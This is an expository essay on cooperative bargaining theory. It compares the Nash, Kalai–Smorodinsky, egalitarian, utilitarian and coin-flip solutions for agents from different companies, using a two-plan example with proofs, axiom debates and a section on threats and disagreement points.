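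Adding a third plan that gives (8, 3.5) reveals flaws in two other rules. The utilitarian solution now selects this plan, which lowers agent 1's payoff from 10 to 8 even though agent 2's best payoff is still 4, so this rule also violates individual monotonicity. The coin still gives (7, 2.5) because the new plan is neither agent's favourite. Both agents would prefer the new plan, so the coin is not always efficient.

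Strong monotonicity, the most demanding condition, requires that adding options without removing any never lowers an agent's payoff. With only plan B available, every rule gives (4, 4). Adding plan A lowers agent 2's payoff under every rule except the egalitarian one, to 3, 2.67, 2.5 or 1 depending on the rule.

The egalitarian solution achieves this but satisfies only a weaker form of efficiency. If plan B gave (5, 4) instead of (4, 4), the highest point with equal gains would still be (4, 4), and agent 1 would have to discard a unit. Kıbrıs therefore calls the rule only weakly efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both agents. Stastny and colleagues avoid the waste with a slightly different definition, which maximises the lower of the two payoffs among efficient outcomes only.

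The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also violate scale invariance. If agent 2's company multiplies all its payoffs by ten, plan A pays (10, 10) and plan B pays (4, 40). The egalitarian solution then switches to plan A and the utilitarian solution switches to plan B, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The other three rules choose the same lotteries as before.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
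|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Weak form only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fair coin | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The utilitarian row applies when a single outcome has the highest total. If several tie, the rule needs a further principle to choose among them.

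### Why only one rule meets Nash's axioms

The Nash solution meets all four of Nash's axioms. For example, changing an agent's unit of utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same outcome still has the highest product. It is harder to prove that no other rule meets all four. The proof takes any rule that does and shows that it must choose the Nash outcome.

1. Rescale the payoffs. Set each agent's disagreement payoff to 0 and divide its payoffs by its gain at the Nash outcome, so that the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1). In the two-plan example, this means dividing agent 1's payoffs by 6 and agent 2's by 3. Plan A becomes about (1.67, 0.33) and plan B about (0.67, 1.33). By scale invariance, it is enough to show that F chooses (1, 1) in these units.

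2. Show that no feasible outcome has a total above 2. In the example, the frontier *x* + 2*y* = 12 becomes *x* + *y* = 2 in the new units. In general, suppose some feasible point had a total above 2. Lotteries between that point and (1, 1) are also feasible. A small step from (1, 1) towards the point changes the payoffs to (1 + *εa*, 1 + *εb*), where *a* + *b* is positive. The product is then 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*, which exceeds 1 when *ε* is small enough. But (1, 1) already has the highest product, so no such point exists.

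3. Enclose the feasible set in a symmetric triangle. In the example, the triangle has corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If some outcomes leave an agent below its disagreement payoff, a larger triangle with its long side on the same line will do.

4. Apply symmetry and efficiency to the triangle. Symmetry requires F to give both agents the same payoff, and efficiency requires a point on the long side. The only point that fits both is (1, 1).

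5. Apply independence. The original feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). F must therefore choose (1, 1) there as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the Nash outcome, here (6, 3).

In the rescaled units, the Nash outcome gives equal gains, and no outcome has a higher total. An egalitarian and a utilitarian who accepted those units could both accept it. The rescaling is based on the frontier, where agent 1 gives up two units for each unit agent 2 gains, so it treats one unit for agent 2 as worth two for agent 1.

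The proof needs symmetry to select a single division. Kıbrıs describes the rules that satisfy the other three axioms when symmetry is not required. Each maximises (*x* − *d*₁)^*w* (*y* − *d*₂)^(1 − *w*) for some weight *w* between 0 and 1, usually interpreted as agent 1's bargaining power. On the frontier of the two-plan example, the maximum is at *x* = 12*w* and *y* = 6(1 − *w*), as long as this point lies between the two plans. A weight of 1/3 gives (4, 4), 1/2 gives (6, 3), and 5/6 gives (10, 1). Without symmetry, the other axioms therefore allow every division on the frontier.

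If independence is dropped instead, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance remain, and they also allow more than one solution. Besides the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, Kıbrıs lists the equal-area rule, which chooses the frontier point where the set of outcomes agent 1 prefers to that point has the same area as the set agent 2 prefers to it. In the two-plan example with free disposal, this rule gives (6.5, 2.75), which lies between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes.

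### Uniqueness with monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that their solution is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Kıbrıs's proof of this theorem starts from a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's proof for his own solution surrounds the feasible set with a larger symmetric one.

In the two-plan example, we can rescale payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each agent's best payoff is 1. Plan A then becomes (1, 0.25), plan B becomes (0.4, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (2/3, 2/3). The four-sided set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule that meets the axioms must choose (2/3, 2/3) there. The full feasible set contains this set, and each agent's best payoff is 1 in both, so by individual monotonicity each agent must get at least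 2/3 in the full set. Since (2/3, 2/3) is on the full set's frontier, neither agent can get more without the other getting less than 2/3, so the rule must choose (2/3, 2/3) there too.

The proof compares sets only when each agent's best payoff is the same in all of them. Kıbrıs notes that Alvin Roth used this fact in 1979 to replace individual monotonicity with a weaker condition that applies only in such cases.

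The axioms for the egalitarian solution are weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and translation invariance, a weaker form of scale invariance that lets each agent change the zero of its utility but not the unit. In the two-plan example, these axioms select plan B. The square with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) contains the outcomes available when only plan B exists, and weak efficiency and symmetry select (4, 4) there. The full game contains this square, so by strong monotonicity each agent must still get at least 4. Plan B is the only feasible point that gives both agents at least 4.

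The general argument works the same way, with a square whose far corner is the highest point of equal gains. It needs one more step when that corner is only weakly efficient, as in the game where plan B gives (5, 4) and agent 2 cannot get more than 4. A rule might then give agent 1 more than 4. To rule this out, Kıbrıs enlarges the feasible set slightly so that it contains an efficient point where both agents gain 4 + *δ*. The rule must choose that point in the larger set, so by strong monotonicity agent 1 cannot get more than 4 + *δ* in the original set. Since *δ* can be arbitrarily small, agent 1 gets exactly 4.

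### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The classical utilitarians offered little argument for adding up people's welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves quotes Jeremy Bentham's instruction to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, and observes that Bentham never justified summing in particular. Harsanyi tried to supply that justification with his aggregation theorem.

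The theorem concerns a ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall, such as a neutral adviser to both companies might use. It has three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which allow utility numbers to represent it.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, then it is at least as good overall, and if at least one individual also finds it strictly better, then it is better overall.

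If a ranking meets these conditions, there are positive weights λ₁ and λ₂ such that it ranks options by the total λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the individuals' utilities. Greaves states the result as a plain sum of suitably scaled utilities, which is equivalent because multiplying a utility by a positive weight only changes its unit.

The conditions exclude, for example, a ranking by the product of payoffs. That product is highest at a lottery, (6, 3), whereas an expected-utility ranking can never place a lottery above both of the plans it mixes. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, because rankings with different weights can meet all three conditions.

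In the two-plan example, the weighted total is λ₁(10 − 6*q*) + λ₂(1 + 3*q*), which rises with *q* if λ₂ is more than twice λ₁ and falls if it is less. A ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ of 1 to 1 therefore selects plan A, and a ratio of 1 to 3 selects plan B. At exactly 1 to 2, every point on the frontier has the same weighted total.

One might hope to find the weights by putting the two utility functions on a common scale, but there are several ways to do this, and they disagree:

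| What the weights equalise | λ₂/λ₁ | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The units as the companies wrote them | 1 | Plan A |
| Each agent's gain from disagreement to its best plan | 2.5 | Plan B |
| Each agent's gain from its worse plan to its better plan | 2 | Every point on the frontier ties |
| The variance of payoffs over the game's four cells | About 2.5 | Plan B |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines variance scaling as a way for distant agents with different values to compromise. In one example, two players each get 0 without a compromise. After scaling, the outcome with the highest total gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player would do better to refuse. A weighted sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so any rule that maximizes one needs a separate requirement that nobody ends up worse off than without a deal.

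Treutlein also shows that agents who each maximise a weighted sum generally need to use the same weights to reach an efficient outcome. He proves this for games in which each player's action adds separately to everyone's payoff and the frontiers are smooth. In the two-plan example, using different weights can leave both agents with nothing. If agent 1 used weights of 1 to 1 and agent 2 used weights of 1 to 3, agent 1 would choose plan A and agent 2 would choose plan B.

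### When the rules agree

Two companies don't need to agree on a rule if all the rules they would consider give the same outcome. All five rules do so when one outcome is both agents' favorite and gives them equal gains. If the game is symmetric in the units the companies use, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the efficient outcome with equal payoffs. That outcome also has the highest total payoff, though others may tie with it.

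If the game becomes symmetric only after rescaling the agents' payoffs, every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule still agrees, but the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions may not. For example, in the asymmetric game of Stastny and colleagues, the plans pay (4, 1) and (2, 2). The Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a fair coin toss between the plans all give expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). The egalitarian solution chooses (2, 2) and the utilitarian solution chooses (4, 1), because both compare the agents' units.

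Kıbrıs works through a case with a curved frontier. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If they fail to agree, both get a payoff of 0. The table shows the tariff that each solution recommends under four assumptions about their payoffs; the utilitarian column was calculated from the same payoffs.

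| Union's payoff | Candidate's payoff | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *t* | *t* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any tariff |
| 1 − *t* | √*t* | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| √(1 − *t*) | √*t* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2(1 − *t*) | *t* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first and third rows are symmetric, so the rules agree or, in one case, tie. The last row is the same as the first except that the Union's unit is doubled, which affects only the two rules that compare units.

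In the second row, the square root makes the candidate more risk-averse than the Union, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give it a lower tariff than in the first row. Kıbrıs notes that this holds generally for these two solutions: an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The egalitarian solution matches Kalai–Smorodinsky in this row because each side's best payoff is 1, so equal fractions of the best payoff are also equal gains. A tariff of 0.38 gives each side about 0.62, more than the expected payoff of 0.5 from a coin flip between tariffs of 0 and 1.

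The rules also agree when there is a fixed prize to divide and each agent's payoff is proportional to its share. The feasible set is then a right-angled triangle, in which one agent can take everything and leave the other with its disagreement payoff. Rachmilevitch observes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that on triangles every weakly efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution satisfies midpoint domination, which guarantees each agent at least half of its largest possible gain. Giving each agent half uses up the whole prize, so all these solutions divide it equally, as the coin does on average. If the agents also value the prize in the same unit, the egalitarian solution divides it equally too.

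The feasible set in the two-plan example is also triangular, but it differs from these because even the less favourable plan gives each agent something. Midpoint domination therefore requires only that agent 1 get at least 5 and agent 2 at least 2. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and coin outcomes meet this requirement. The egalitarian outcome does not, because it gives agent 1 only 4, and neither does the utilitarian outcome, because it gives agent 2 only 1.

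When the rules disagree, the difference can be very small. Agent 1 gets 0.67 more from the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome than from the Nash outcome, and agent 2 gets 0.33 less. If agent 1 could have the Nash outcome, (6, 3), for certain, it would expect to gain by holding out for the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome only if it put the risk of ending with nothing below 10%. If agent 2 could have the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome for certain, it would expect to gain by holding out for the Nash outcome only if it put that risk below about 11%. Each agent has reason to take a much larger risk over the choice between the two plans themselves, since it can gain by insisting on the plan it prefers even if breakdown is slightly more likely than agreement.

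## Which of the axioms can agents reasonably reject?

Every axiom disadvantages some agent in some game, but that alone is a poor reason to reject it. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not. In the two-plan example, the Nash outcome is (6, 3) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (6.67, 2.67), so agent 1 has a motive to reject independence. But suppose a regulator caps the chance of plan A at one half, which removes every lottery worth more than 7 to agent 1. The Nash outcome stays at (6, 3) while the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to (5.6, 3.2), so agent 1 now has a motive to defend independence.

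A company that writes its program before knowing which games the program will face can't rely on objections like that. It needs objections it would still accept if the agents swapped places. It may also need different axioms for different purposes, since, as Kıbrıs points out, an axiom that suits one kind of negotiation may not suit another.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In ordinary negotiations, an option that strongly favours one side can help that side even if nobody ends up choosing it, because the side can offer to drop it in return for a concession. The regulator's cap removes all of agent 1's options of this kind but leaves agent 2's favourite, plan B, in place. The Nash solution still gives the same division, which seems odd if the removed options were of any use to agent 1.

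R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised a similar objection in 1957. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022), they complained that the axiom covers cuts that favour one agent and so seem to call for a change in the division. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes the point in terms of aspirations, since the amount an agent can hope for may change when the most it could get changes.

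The main reply is that aspirations depend on what counts as an option. Suppose agent 1's company adds a plan C that pays (12, 0). Nobody expects the agents to choose plan C, since agent 2 would gain nothing from it. But it raises agent 1's best payoff to 12, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from (6.67, 2.67) to (7.2, 2.4). The Nash outcome stays at (6, 3). Under independence, adding an option can change the agreement only if the new agreement was impossible before. The companies therefore don't have to settle which far-fetched plans belong on the list.

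Nash had misgivings about the axiom himself, but he also gave a defence of this kind. *Independence and implementation* (2011) reports his view that bargainers usually lack information about which alternatives are truly available, and that a proposed compromise competes only with others not too different from it. At (6, 3), for instance, the Nash solution depends only on the nearby trade-off, where agent 1 gives up two units for each unit agent 2 gains.

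Another argument for the Nash solution doesn't use independence. Treutlein favours an axiom called multilateral stability, which Lensberg introduced in 1988 for bargains among several agents. It requires that if some agents' payoffs are fixed after everyone has agreed, and the others renegotiate what remains, those others end up with the same payoffs as before. The Nash solution is again the only one that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, scale invariance and a slightly stronger form of symmetry.

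For example, suppose three agents divide 12 units and agent 1 can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each agent 4. If agent 3 takes its 4 and leaves, the other two divide the remaining 8 equally, so their shares stay the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (2.4, 4.8, 4.8), because agent 1's best payoff is half that of the others. If agent 3 leaves with 4.8, the same rule divides the remaining 7.2 into about 3.27 for agent 1 and 3.93 for agent 2, so agent 1 would want to reopen the deal.

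Even when a solution satisfies independence, the outcome can still depend on how the parties describe the game. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat a person's competing moral theories as bargainers and show that the Nash solution for two choices can change depending on whether the person makes them separately or together.

The two companies would face the same difficulty if they had a second project that mirrored the first, with a plan A that pays (1, 10) and a plan B that pays (4, 4). The Nash solution gives (6, 3) and (3, 6) when applied to each project separately, so each agent gets 9 in total. When applied to both at once, it selects plan A in both projects, and each agent gets 11. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give each agent 11 when applied to both projects together, but only 9.33 and 8, respectively, when applied separately. The utilitarian solution gives 11 either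 way. Two agents that both use the Nash solution may therefore still disagree about how many projects to bargain over at once.

Some positions also fall between accepting independence and rejecting it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether aspirations should matter, but find a weaker condition compelling, namely that adding or removing options should make no difference if the Pareto frontier stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets this condition, provided the disagreement point doesn't move.

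Thomson describes later axioms that apply independence only when a change is balanced between the agents. One version, which Treutlein sets out, applies it only when the agents' best payoffs shrink in the same proportion. For example, if a regulator capped each agent's payoff at 80% of its best, which is 8 for agent 1 and 3.2 for agent 2, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would stay at (6.67, 2.67).

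Nalebuff (2019) restricts independence for another reason. He shows that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether the parties measure their gains over no agreement or their sacrifices from an ideal, and he looks for solutions that give the same result both ways. If each agent's payoffs run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best, every such solution lies between the outcome with the highest total and the outcome with equal gains. In the two-plan example, these two outcomes are plan B and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. That range excludes plan A and the fair coin, but includes the Nash outcome and leaves much of the dispute open.

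An agent can reasonably reject independence in its full form if it has another way to stop the parties from padding the list of options. The case for independence is much stronger if each company can add plans at will.

### Monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which prevents new options from hurting an agent when the other agent's best payoff stays the same. In a standard example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (0.75, 0.75). New options then move the frontier out to a single straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7).

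For every positive payoff agent 1 might receive, agent 2 can now get more than before. Yet the Nash outcome moves to (1, 0.7), which cuts agent 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.70. Agent 2 has an obvious complaint about the Nash solution, since its payoff fell even though its options improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent about 0.77.

The defence is that helping agent 1 now takes much less from agent 2. On the old frontier, moving past (0.75, 0.75) in agent 1's favour meant that agent 2 lost three units for each unit agent 1 gained. On the new frontier, agent 2 loses 0.3 units. The Nash solution favours a small move whenever one agent's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. The new frontier includes (0.75, 0.775), and moving from there to (1, 0.7) raises agent 1's payoff by 33% and lowers agent 2's by about 10%.

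Two companies that expected to be in each position equally often might both accept this trade-off. If a payoff of 1 is worth the same to a company in either position, it would average 0.85 under the Nash solution and 0.77 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

However, a company that knows its position can act on the complaint before bargaining starts. Suppose plan A in the two-plan example gives agent 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Under the Nash solution, agent 2 ends up worse off than in the original example, so its company would do better to turn down the improvement. Agent 1 would then forgo a gain of 2 so that agent 2 could avoid a loss of 0.33. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the company would welcome the improvement. This difference in incentives is a better argument for monotonicity than the appeal to fairness, at least where companies can influence which options exist.

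The protection is incomplete because individual monotonicity doesn't apply when the other agent's best payoff changes. Agent 2's company would still prefer that nobody had thought of plan A.

Of the rules compared here, only the egalitarian solution removes that motive too, and it does so by comparing the two agents' gains. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, prove that in games where groups of players can cooperate, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones that satisfy some other weak axioms. These solutions equalise gains on a scale that compares different players' utilities. An agent that wants a guarantee that new options will never make it worse off therefore has to accept such a scale.

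Treutlein rejects the idea of fairness behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, that an agent whose best option is better should do better in the bargain. He thinks a fair division splits the gains equally or according to the agents' power. He adds that an equal split makes sense only if the agents have a common currency that they value equally.

### Do different agents' gains share a common scale?

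Suppose agent 1's company halves all its payoff numbers, so the payoffs become (5, 1) for plan A and (2, 4) for plan B. This changes none of agent 1's preferences. The Nash solution still gives plan B a probability of 2/3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives it 5/9. The egalitarian solution changes from plan B for certain to plan B with probability 2/3, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 3). The utilitarian solution was plan A, but now every lottery on the frontier has a total expected payoff of 6, so they are all tied.

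Stastny and colleagues give the usual argument for scale invariance, that nobody can compare utility between individuals. Reading each other's source code doesn't give agents a common unit, because rescaling the payoff numbers in a program leaves its choices unchanged.

Refusing all comparisons has the drawback of ignoring how much more one agent has at stake than the other. Suppose agent 2's company needs the joint project to survive, while for agent 1's company it is a minor side business. A scale-invariant rule divides the surplus as it would if their situations were reversed, as long as the payoff ratios stay the same.

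Defenders of scale invariance can answer that a selfish agent may bargain just as hard over a small gain as over a large one. They can add that an agent that cares little about this project could give way on it in return for a concession elsewhere, so a wider negotiation would reflect the strength of its preference. But this second answer doesn't apply to two agents that have only this project to bargain over.

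Money is the most obvious common scale. Suppose the payoffs in the two-plan example were millions of dollars, both companies valued money linearly, and they could pay each other. They could choose plan A, which earns $11 million in total, and agent 1 could pay $4.5 million to agent 2. Each would end up with $5.5 million, more than either would get from plan B. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all select this division, and no other division would have a higher total.

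But the two-plan example doesn't allow such payments. The agents could still measure gains in dollars, but a company short of cash may value a million dollars far more than a rich one does. If the agents measured gains by willingness to pay, the richer company's wishes would count for more.

One of Treutlein's examples shows that resources are no better as a general measure. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice gains one unit of utility per unit of resource. Bob's returns diminish separately on what each person spends, so it takes *x*²/2 units of one person's resources to give him *x* units of utility.

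If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which raises their payoffs to about 11.3 and 3.85. Bob is better off even though total spending on his goals falls from 5 to 3.7, because two small amounts achieve more than one large one. Measuring the deal in resources would therefore make it look like a loss for him.

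A third possibility is to measure each agent's payoff on its own range, from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best. This gives the agents' ranges equal importance without assuming that they contain equal welfare. But it still doesn't determine a division. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) lists three solutions that use this scale: the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the rescaled payoffs. In the two-plan example, they give (6, 3), (6.67, 2.67) and (4, 4) respectively.

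Some scales instead run from an agent's worst option to its best, and these can depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant administrator who gives some credence to each of two moral theories, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table gives each theory's score for four applications.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
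|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the administrator considers only the first three applications, gives the theories equal weight and scales each from its worst option to its best, eradicating the disease has the highest total. Adding the rat experiments stretches the first theory's range from 10 points to 70, so the differences between its other scores count for less and the cash transfers have the highest total. Yet neither theory ranks the rat experiments above any other application. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the administrator could avoid this by measuring the spread of scores only on the Pareto frontier.

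Any rule that compares units also gives companies a reason to misstate their payoffs. Under the egalitarian solution, agent 1's company gains by understating its payoffs. If it divides them all by ten, plan A's payoffs appear to be (1, 1), and the rule selects plan A. Under the utilitarian solution, agent 2's company gains by exaggerating its payoffs. If it triples them, the total is 16 for plan B and 13 for plan A, so the rule selects plan B.

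Scale invariance prevents both tricks from working, but a company can also lie about ratios. If agent 1's company claims that plan B is worth 0 to it instead of 4, the Nash solution gives plan B only a one-third chance, which raises agent 1's true payoff from 6 to 8 and lowers agent 2's from 3 to 2. If agent 2's company also claims that plan A is worth 0 to it, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a fair coin flip between the plans, with true payoffs of 7 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2.

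Transparent agents may be able to detect a program whose stated preferences differ from the ones it acts on. But if a company builds an agent that really does value plan B at nothing, there is no lie to detect. Such an agent would give up plan B for any chance of plan A. This design is risky because if agent 2 insists on plan B, the company's agent has no reason to accept it rather than let the talks fail, and the company could lose a payoff worth 4.

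Scale invariance is therefore a sensible default for agents whose developers don't know each other. An agent can reasonably reject it when both sides already share a unit of value that they can check and, ideally, use to pay each other.

### Symmetry and unequal weights

The symmetry axiom matters in the two-plan example even though the example isn't symmetric. Without that axiom, Nash's other axioms allow every point on the frontier.

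Schelling (1959) argued for dropping the symmetry axiom in *For the abandonment of symmetry in game theory*. Harsanyi disagreed, and Innocenti (2008) traces their debate in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*. In the RAND Corporation's edition of his paper, *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, Schelling argues that the "moveless" bargaining game analysed by Nash, Harsanyi and others may not exist, or may differ in character from what they supposed. In a moveless game, the parties have nothing to do but agree. Real bargainers make offers and commitments, and one side may have better opportunities to do so than the other.

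This objection is strong if the axiom is meant as a prediction, but weaker if the agents are looking for a common standard. In a symmetric game the payoffs favour neither agent, so an agent that wants an unequal division must point to something relevant that the payoffs leave out.

Treutlein thinks each side's contribution should affect what is fair, and notes that a rule which treats agents alike on the basis of their payoffs ignores contributions. The number of people or companies that each agent represents might also matter. The weighted Nash solution can account for such facts by giving a larger exponent to one agent's gain.

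In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) gives these weights a concrete meaning by proving that the weighted solutions are exactly those the ordinary Nash solution produces when the game contains several copies of the original bargainers. Suppose agent 2 represents two companies, each of which receives agent 2's payoff. The product of the three gains is then *x* × *y* × *y*, which is highest under plan B. If agent 1 represents two companies and agent 2 represents one, the product is highest at (8, 2). The ordinary solution would reach plan A only if agent 1 represented at least five times as many companies as agent 2.

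Treutlein uses a similar example to argue against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Three players divide a surplus of 1, but players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to their shared goal and half to player 3. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal, which is one-third for each player. Treutlein thinks the Nash division is right, since players 1 and 2 would also have received a third each if their goals had differed.

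But counting players gives companies a reason to create more of them. Agent 2's company could split into two subsidiaries, or run two copies of its agent, and demand plan B on behalf of both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that under the weighted Nash solution, splitting one bargainer into two identical ones makes no difference if the two divide its original weight between them, since *x*^α × *x*^β = *x*^(α + β). The parties still have to fix each side's total weight in advance, basing it on something that neither side can easily multiply.

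If the agents can't agree on what should determine their weights, arguing about weights only repeats the original dispute. Agent 2 can defend plan B by claiming two-thirds of the total weight, and agent 1 can defend plan A by claiming five-sixths. An agent can reasonably reject symmetry by citing a specific fact that both sides can check, but not by declaring that it has more bargaining power.

### Efficiency

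Two agents have no obvious reason to choose an outcome when both could do better. Efficiency is also hard to reject while keeping the other axioms. Treutlein notes that in Nash's theorem without symmetry, efficiency can be replaced by the weaker condition that every agent gets strictly more than its disagreement payoff. Together with scale invariance and independence, this condition leaves only the weighted Nash solutions, all of which are efficient.

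The two-plan example, with free disposal, shows why. Suppose a rule chose (5, 2), even though (6, 3) is possible.

1. Multiply agent 1's payoffs by 5/6 and agent 2's by 2/3. By scale invariance, the rule's choice must change in the same way, from (5, 2) to about (4.17, 1.33).
2. Every outcome in this smaller game was also possible in the original one, because the agents could have thrown away part of their payoffs. The smaller game also contains (5, 2), which is where (6, 3) ends up after the change.
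3. By independence, the rule must therefore still choose (5, 2). This contradicts the first step.

The same argument rules out any other inefficient choice that gives both agents something.

An agent may still be willing to waste part of the surplus to protect itself from exploitation. Suppose agent 2 thinks that (6, 3) is fair, but its program accepts anything better than 0. Agent 1's company can then demand plan A and get 10. If agent 2's program instead accepts plan A only 59% of the time and otherwise ends the talks, demanding plan A gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 5.9, slightly less than the 6 it would get from (6, 3). If agent 1 insists on plan A anyway, agent 2's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.59. But if agent 1's company foresees the policy, it has no reason to demand plan A, and none of the surplus is wasted.

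Stastny and colleagues find a related trade-off among learning agents. They built agents that could switch between maximising the total payoff and following a standard that also penalises inequality. These flexible agents clashed with others less often. But when a flexible agent meets a partner willing to follow only the second standard, it follows that standard too, so partners can exploit its flexibility.

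Refusing some demands wastes more when the other side is sincere. Suppose agent 1 believes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is fair and won't ask for less. To keep agent 1 from gaining by that demand, agent 2 would have to refuse it at least 10% of the time, and both agents would lose about a tenth of what they could have had. For plan A, agent 2 would have to refuse at least 40% of the time. The waste therefore grows as the agents' ideas of fairness get further apart.

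A transparent agent's program can respond to what the other program demands, while a bargaining solution's choice depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. An agent can thus accept efficiency as a condition on the division both sides should aim for, without promising to accept every efficient division the other side might insist on.

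## Should threats and early commitments affect the division?

So far, the disagreement point in the two-plan example has been fixed at (0, 0), but an agent may be able to change it. Suppose agent 1 acquires a button that lowers agent 2's payoff by four units and leaves agent 1's unchanged. Agent 1's company programs it to press the button if the talks fail, so the disagreement point becomes (0, −4). The payoffs from both plans stay the same, and agent 1 doesn't press the button if the agents agree.

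| Rule | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4, 4 | 6.67, 2.67 |
| Nash | 6, 3 | 10, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67, 2.67 | 7.69, 2.15 |
| Fair coin | 7, 2.5 | 7, 2.5 |
| Utilitarian | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |

The first three rules measure each agent's gain from the disagreement point. When disagreement gets worse for agent 2, every agreement counts as a larger gain for agent 2, so these rules shift the division towards agent 1. Any solution that measures gains this way rewards whoever can move the disagreement point. The coin and the utilitarian solution don't measure gains, so the button doesn't affect them.

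### Nash's threat game

In his first paper on bargaining, Nash treated the disagreement point as fixed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model in two stages:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which is a strategy for the original game, possibly a randomised one. The expected payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point.
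2. The players receive the Nash solution measured from that point.

A player therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the agreement, even if carrying it out would hurt that player too. The final outcome always lies on the Pareto frontier, so a threat that raises one player's payoff lowers the other's. Nash showed that this contest has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs.

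In the two-plan example, if the threats lead to payoffs of *d*₁ and *d*₂, the Nash solution gives agent 1

*x* = 6 + (*d*₁ − 2*d*₂)/2.

Agent 1 wants to maximize *d*₁ − 2*d*₂, and agent 2 wants to minimize it. It equals 8 if both choose plan A, −4 if both choose plan B, and 0 if they mismatch. Agent 1 therefore does best to threaten plan A, whatever agent 2 threatens, and agent 2 does best to threaten plan B. These threats produce a mismatch, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agents get (6, 3). Without any buttons, Nash's threat game gives the same division as his original solution.

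The button lowers *d*₂ by 4, which raises agent 1's final payoff from 6 to 10. Agent 1 would gain from the threat even if pressing the button also lowered its own payoff by 6 units. The disagreement point would then be (−6, −4), and the agents would settle on (7, 2.5).

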